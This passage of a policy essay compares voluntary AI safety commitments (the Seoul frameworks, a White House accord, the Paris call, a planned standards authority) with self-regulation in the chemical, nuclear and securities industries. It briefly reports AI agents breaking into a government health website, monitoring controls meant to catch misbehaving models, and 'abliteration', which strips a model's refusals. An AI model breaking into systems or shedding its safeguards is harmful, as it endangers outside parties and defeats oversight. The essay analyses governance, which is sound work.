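In other ways the scoring was generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a useful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Companies that make no audio or images also got all four points for labelling AI-generated audio and images, which added 13 percentage points to their scores. Five companies scored only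 11 points each, so more than a third of such a company's score could come from a commitment that did not apply to it.

The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the answers, whereas two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half. Differences in scoring could easily explain a one-point gap, like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, but are unlikely to explain one as large as that between OpenAI and Apple.

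The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with about 40% for the other companies. Membership counted as evidence of information sharing, but even if it earned each member two points, that would explain only about 7 percentage points of the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first companies to sign, which included all six, were already working in ways that matched the commitments. If so, neither the Forum nor the commitments did much to raise the members' scores.

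The study did not compare companies' behaviour before and after they signed, so it could not test whether the promises changed anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within about six months what they did for each commitment, especially anything they would not have done otherwise.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that explain what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would keep their models below it. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it below that level. Four more companies joined later. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in February 2025.

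Checking whether a document exists is easier than checking whether a company "empowers" a team. In March 2025, METR counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories (60%).

In late 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the quality of the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best practice from every framework would have reached only 52%. Most companies did not say what level of capability would make them pause development. SaferAI's criteria are stricter than the text that the companies signed, so a company with a low score has a weak framework but has not necessarily broken its commitments.

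Vague wording makes it hard to establish that a company has broken a safety commitment. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published details of its safety tests only weeks later. Sixty British members of parliament accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments, but Google said it was honouring them. The commitments included transparency but set no deadline for providing it after a release, so both sides could defend their reading.

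### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, announced on 29 September 2026, is one page long. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

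1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

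This is a sensible response to the Hugging Face attack. A board committee that had heard about the warning signs in May might have asked why the tests were continuing.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also provides for no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could pass their audits while meeting very different standards. None of the four layers requires the results to be published, so anyone repeating Wang and colleagues' study would have little to score.

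CNA reported that the White House announced a timetable on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and have announced how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 promises, but an auditor hired on 31 December would have only a month before the board's review. A month is long enough to confirm that a team exists and has written rules, but probably too short to find out whether the monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, since a METR researcher spent weeks testing the monitors at Anthropic alone. Each company also sets its own standards. Some boards have limited power over the person they are supposed to restrain. At Meta, for example, Mark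 Zuckerberg holds most of the votes and can replace the directors.

The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD, Amazon's founder and two Palantir executives attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. It therefore leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, two of the industry's most important companies.

### The Paris call

Six weeks later, Microsoft did sign the Paris call, a declaration organised by France's president, Emmanuel Macron. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both. The first list of supporters, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but no longer listed the Japanese company Sakana AI. The declaration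 remains open to others.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google, Meta and China also did not sign, and no Chinese developer appears on either list.

The Paris call covers much more than the accord. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut their models down, including during training and internal use. They also agree to work on rapid alerts about serious incidents. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, which might have helped the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. Both sides agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them. If they do, outsiders could compare companies using test results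 instead of press releases.

But the declaration has no deadlines or penalties, and some of its promises are easy to avoid. For example, developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for urgent progress on verification but creates nothing to carry it out. Stanciuc notes that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks means of enforcement.

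Google and Meta have promised audits by fixed dates, and Microsoft and Mistral have promised the shutdown mechanisms in the Paris call. None of the four has promised both. A company that signs only the agreement it finds easier can still present itself as committed to safety.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want their new body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to settle some of the questions that these agreements leave open. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, it would write guidelines for reporting incidents, decide what qualifications auditors need, define how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments and support outside organisations that test models before release.

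The authority is still a plan. In its policy statement, OpenAI writes that it will work with other developers on standards, "building a voluntary effort now, with or without government support", but does not name the authority or announce a launch.

The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. FINRA is a private body, but US law requires nearly all firms that trade securities for the public to join. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel them, and an expelled firm loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

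*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned authority's enforcement powers are still undecided. A developer that disliked a rule could leave and keep selling its models. Leaving would be costly only if large customers, insurers or government agencies insisted on the authority's approval.

The three companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. According to Asianet Newsable, the White House had told them to find industry consensus before the government became involved. Meta is an obstacle to that consensus. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. His opposition could leave the authority without government backing, as well as without Meta as a member.

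The founders also disagree about whether the authority should test models itself. Some people in the working group think CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. But without another source of money, the companies being tested would be paying for the second tester.

Its advisers might also lack independence. The working group has considered Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Few people know more about testing frontier models. But if Barnes became an adviser, the head of an evaluator would be advising the body that decides which evaluators are qualified. Her appointment would also make the industry more reliant on METR, which would increase the risk of a shared failure.

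### What other industries achieved

The chemical industry tried something similar after the Bhopal disaster. Its American trade association required members to follow Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public. During the 1990s members mostly assessed themselves, and the association had no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox published a study in 2000 that compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the reports of toxic releases that American factories must file with the government. Members' emissions fell, but so did everyone else's, and there was evidence that members improved more slowly. The companies that joined had also tended to pollute more than others in their line of business. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation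 is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later also found that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution, and estimated that members' plants polluted about 16% more than they would have outside the programme. But in a separate study they found that the programme reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes headlines, while the neighbours suffer most of the harm from slow pollution. AI companies may likewise keep their promises best where failure would be visible and expensive for them. If so, they are more likely to keep promises to stop their agents breaking into other companies than promises to prevent harms that nobody can trace to a particular model.

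The nuclear operators' institute, INPO, had much more leverage over its members. Its inspection teams include engineers from other companies' plants, who know where problems are often missed. Chief executives learn their plants' grades in front of their peers, and the grades affect what operators pay for insurance. The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s.

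The safety gains at US nuclear plants cannot all be credited to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because every operator joined, which left no non-members for comparison. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience.

The history of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that INPO needed the regulator's backing. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In 1987 the regulator learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to close. INPO then sent a damning assessment to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. Joseph Rees, who recounts this in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the regulator as essential to INPO's authority.

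| Arrangement | Who checks | Penalties | Regulator behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Mostly the members themselves | None explicit | None that enforced the codes |
| INPO | Its own inspectors and engineers from other plants | Poor grades, pressure from peers, dearer insurance | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant |
| FINRA | Its own examiners | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Securities and Exchange Commission |
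| White House Accord | An auditor that each company hires | None | None |
| Paris call | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | None | National authorities, where they have set standards |
| Planned standards authority | Outside auditors that it considers qualified, possibly its own testers | Undecided | None at first |

The accord is closer to Responsible Care than to INPO, although an outside auditor is a real improvement on self-assessment.

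AI developers would find it hard to copy INPO's peer inspections. Most American nuclear operators in the 1980s were local monopolies, so an engineer could inspect another company's plant without learning anything that would help win its customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training systems would gain information worth billions of dollars. Independent evaluators can do this work, but they see fewer companies from the inside than an industry's own engineers would.

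On 10 November 2026, the day after the Paris meeting, Australia announced that it would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluations, manage serious risks and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government acted after OpenAI's agents broke into a government health website. It has not published a draft law, a start date or the size of the penalties.

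Compulsory reports would also let researchers study AI companies as King and Lenox studied chemical companies. If every developer had to report incidents the same way, researchers could compare companies that signed the accord with Microsoft and Amazon, which did not. But Piper Alderman points out that the announcement includes no limits on how the government may use the information in an incident report. A company that fears a report will become evidence against it may describe the incident as narrowly as it can.

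### Would common standards shut out small and open-weight developers?

Small developers have reason to worry about any standard that larger rivals write, because a fixed cost that is minor for Google could drive a smaller company out of the market. Secrecy makes this worse, because developers can't prepare for a test, or work out whether it applies to them, without seeing the rules. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the government's decision not to publish its testing framework.

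Apple came last in Wang and colleagues' scoring and Anthropic, a far smaller company, came second, so the scores do not suggest that a company must be huge to keep its promises. But Anthropic had raised billions of dollars, so its score is little evidence of what a start-up with 20 employees could manage. Cohere scored 43% and Stability AI 37%, partly because some of the commitments made little sense for companies like them.

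That problem is clearest for open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Meta and Stability AI, which have both released open models, scored zero on protecting weights. Protection still matters before a model's release and for models that a company keeps private, but it serves no purpose once anyone can download the weights. Wang and colleagues recommend separate commitments for companies that play different roles.

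Exempting small developers is a common response to the objection about cost. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A law like this would not affect a start-up that adapts an existing model for dentists. Australia has not yet decided where to set its threshold.

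Exemptions based on cost or compute become less reliable as training gets cheaper. Suppose a rule covers only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the cost of reaching a given capability halves every year. A dangerous model that costs $200 million today would cost $50 million in two years, and its developer would be exempt.

It would be safer to give every developer a cheap screening test and fully audit only those whose models show signs of danger. If the test cost $50,000, the audit cost $5 million, and one small developer in ten needed the audit, the average cost would be $550,000 per small developer. Those that needed the audit might still be unable to pay for it, but signs of danger are a better reason for a large bill than the size of the company. The standards body could pay for these audits with fees from its largest members.

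Exemptions based on size would not help a large open-weight developer, which cannot take back a model it has released. The Paris call handles this fairly well by requiring shutdown mechanisms only for operations within a developer's control, which leaves out copies that others have downloaded. It also calls for developers to acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a way of removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, while preserving the benefits of open models. Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face all signed, so companies that depend on open models do not reject common commitments in principle, though they might be less willing to sign commitments that carry penalties.

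A standard can treat open and closed developers equally by specifying a result instead of a method. It could require, for example, that a model not give substantial help with biological weapons even after an attacker has removed its safeguards. A closed developer could meet this requirement by keeping its weights secure and blocking dangerous requests, while an open developer would have to ensure that the model lacked the dangerous knowledge. This may become harder for open developers as models become more capable. If they can't do it, the standard would keep some open models off the market, but it would do so because of a danger that closed models do not pose to the same degree.
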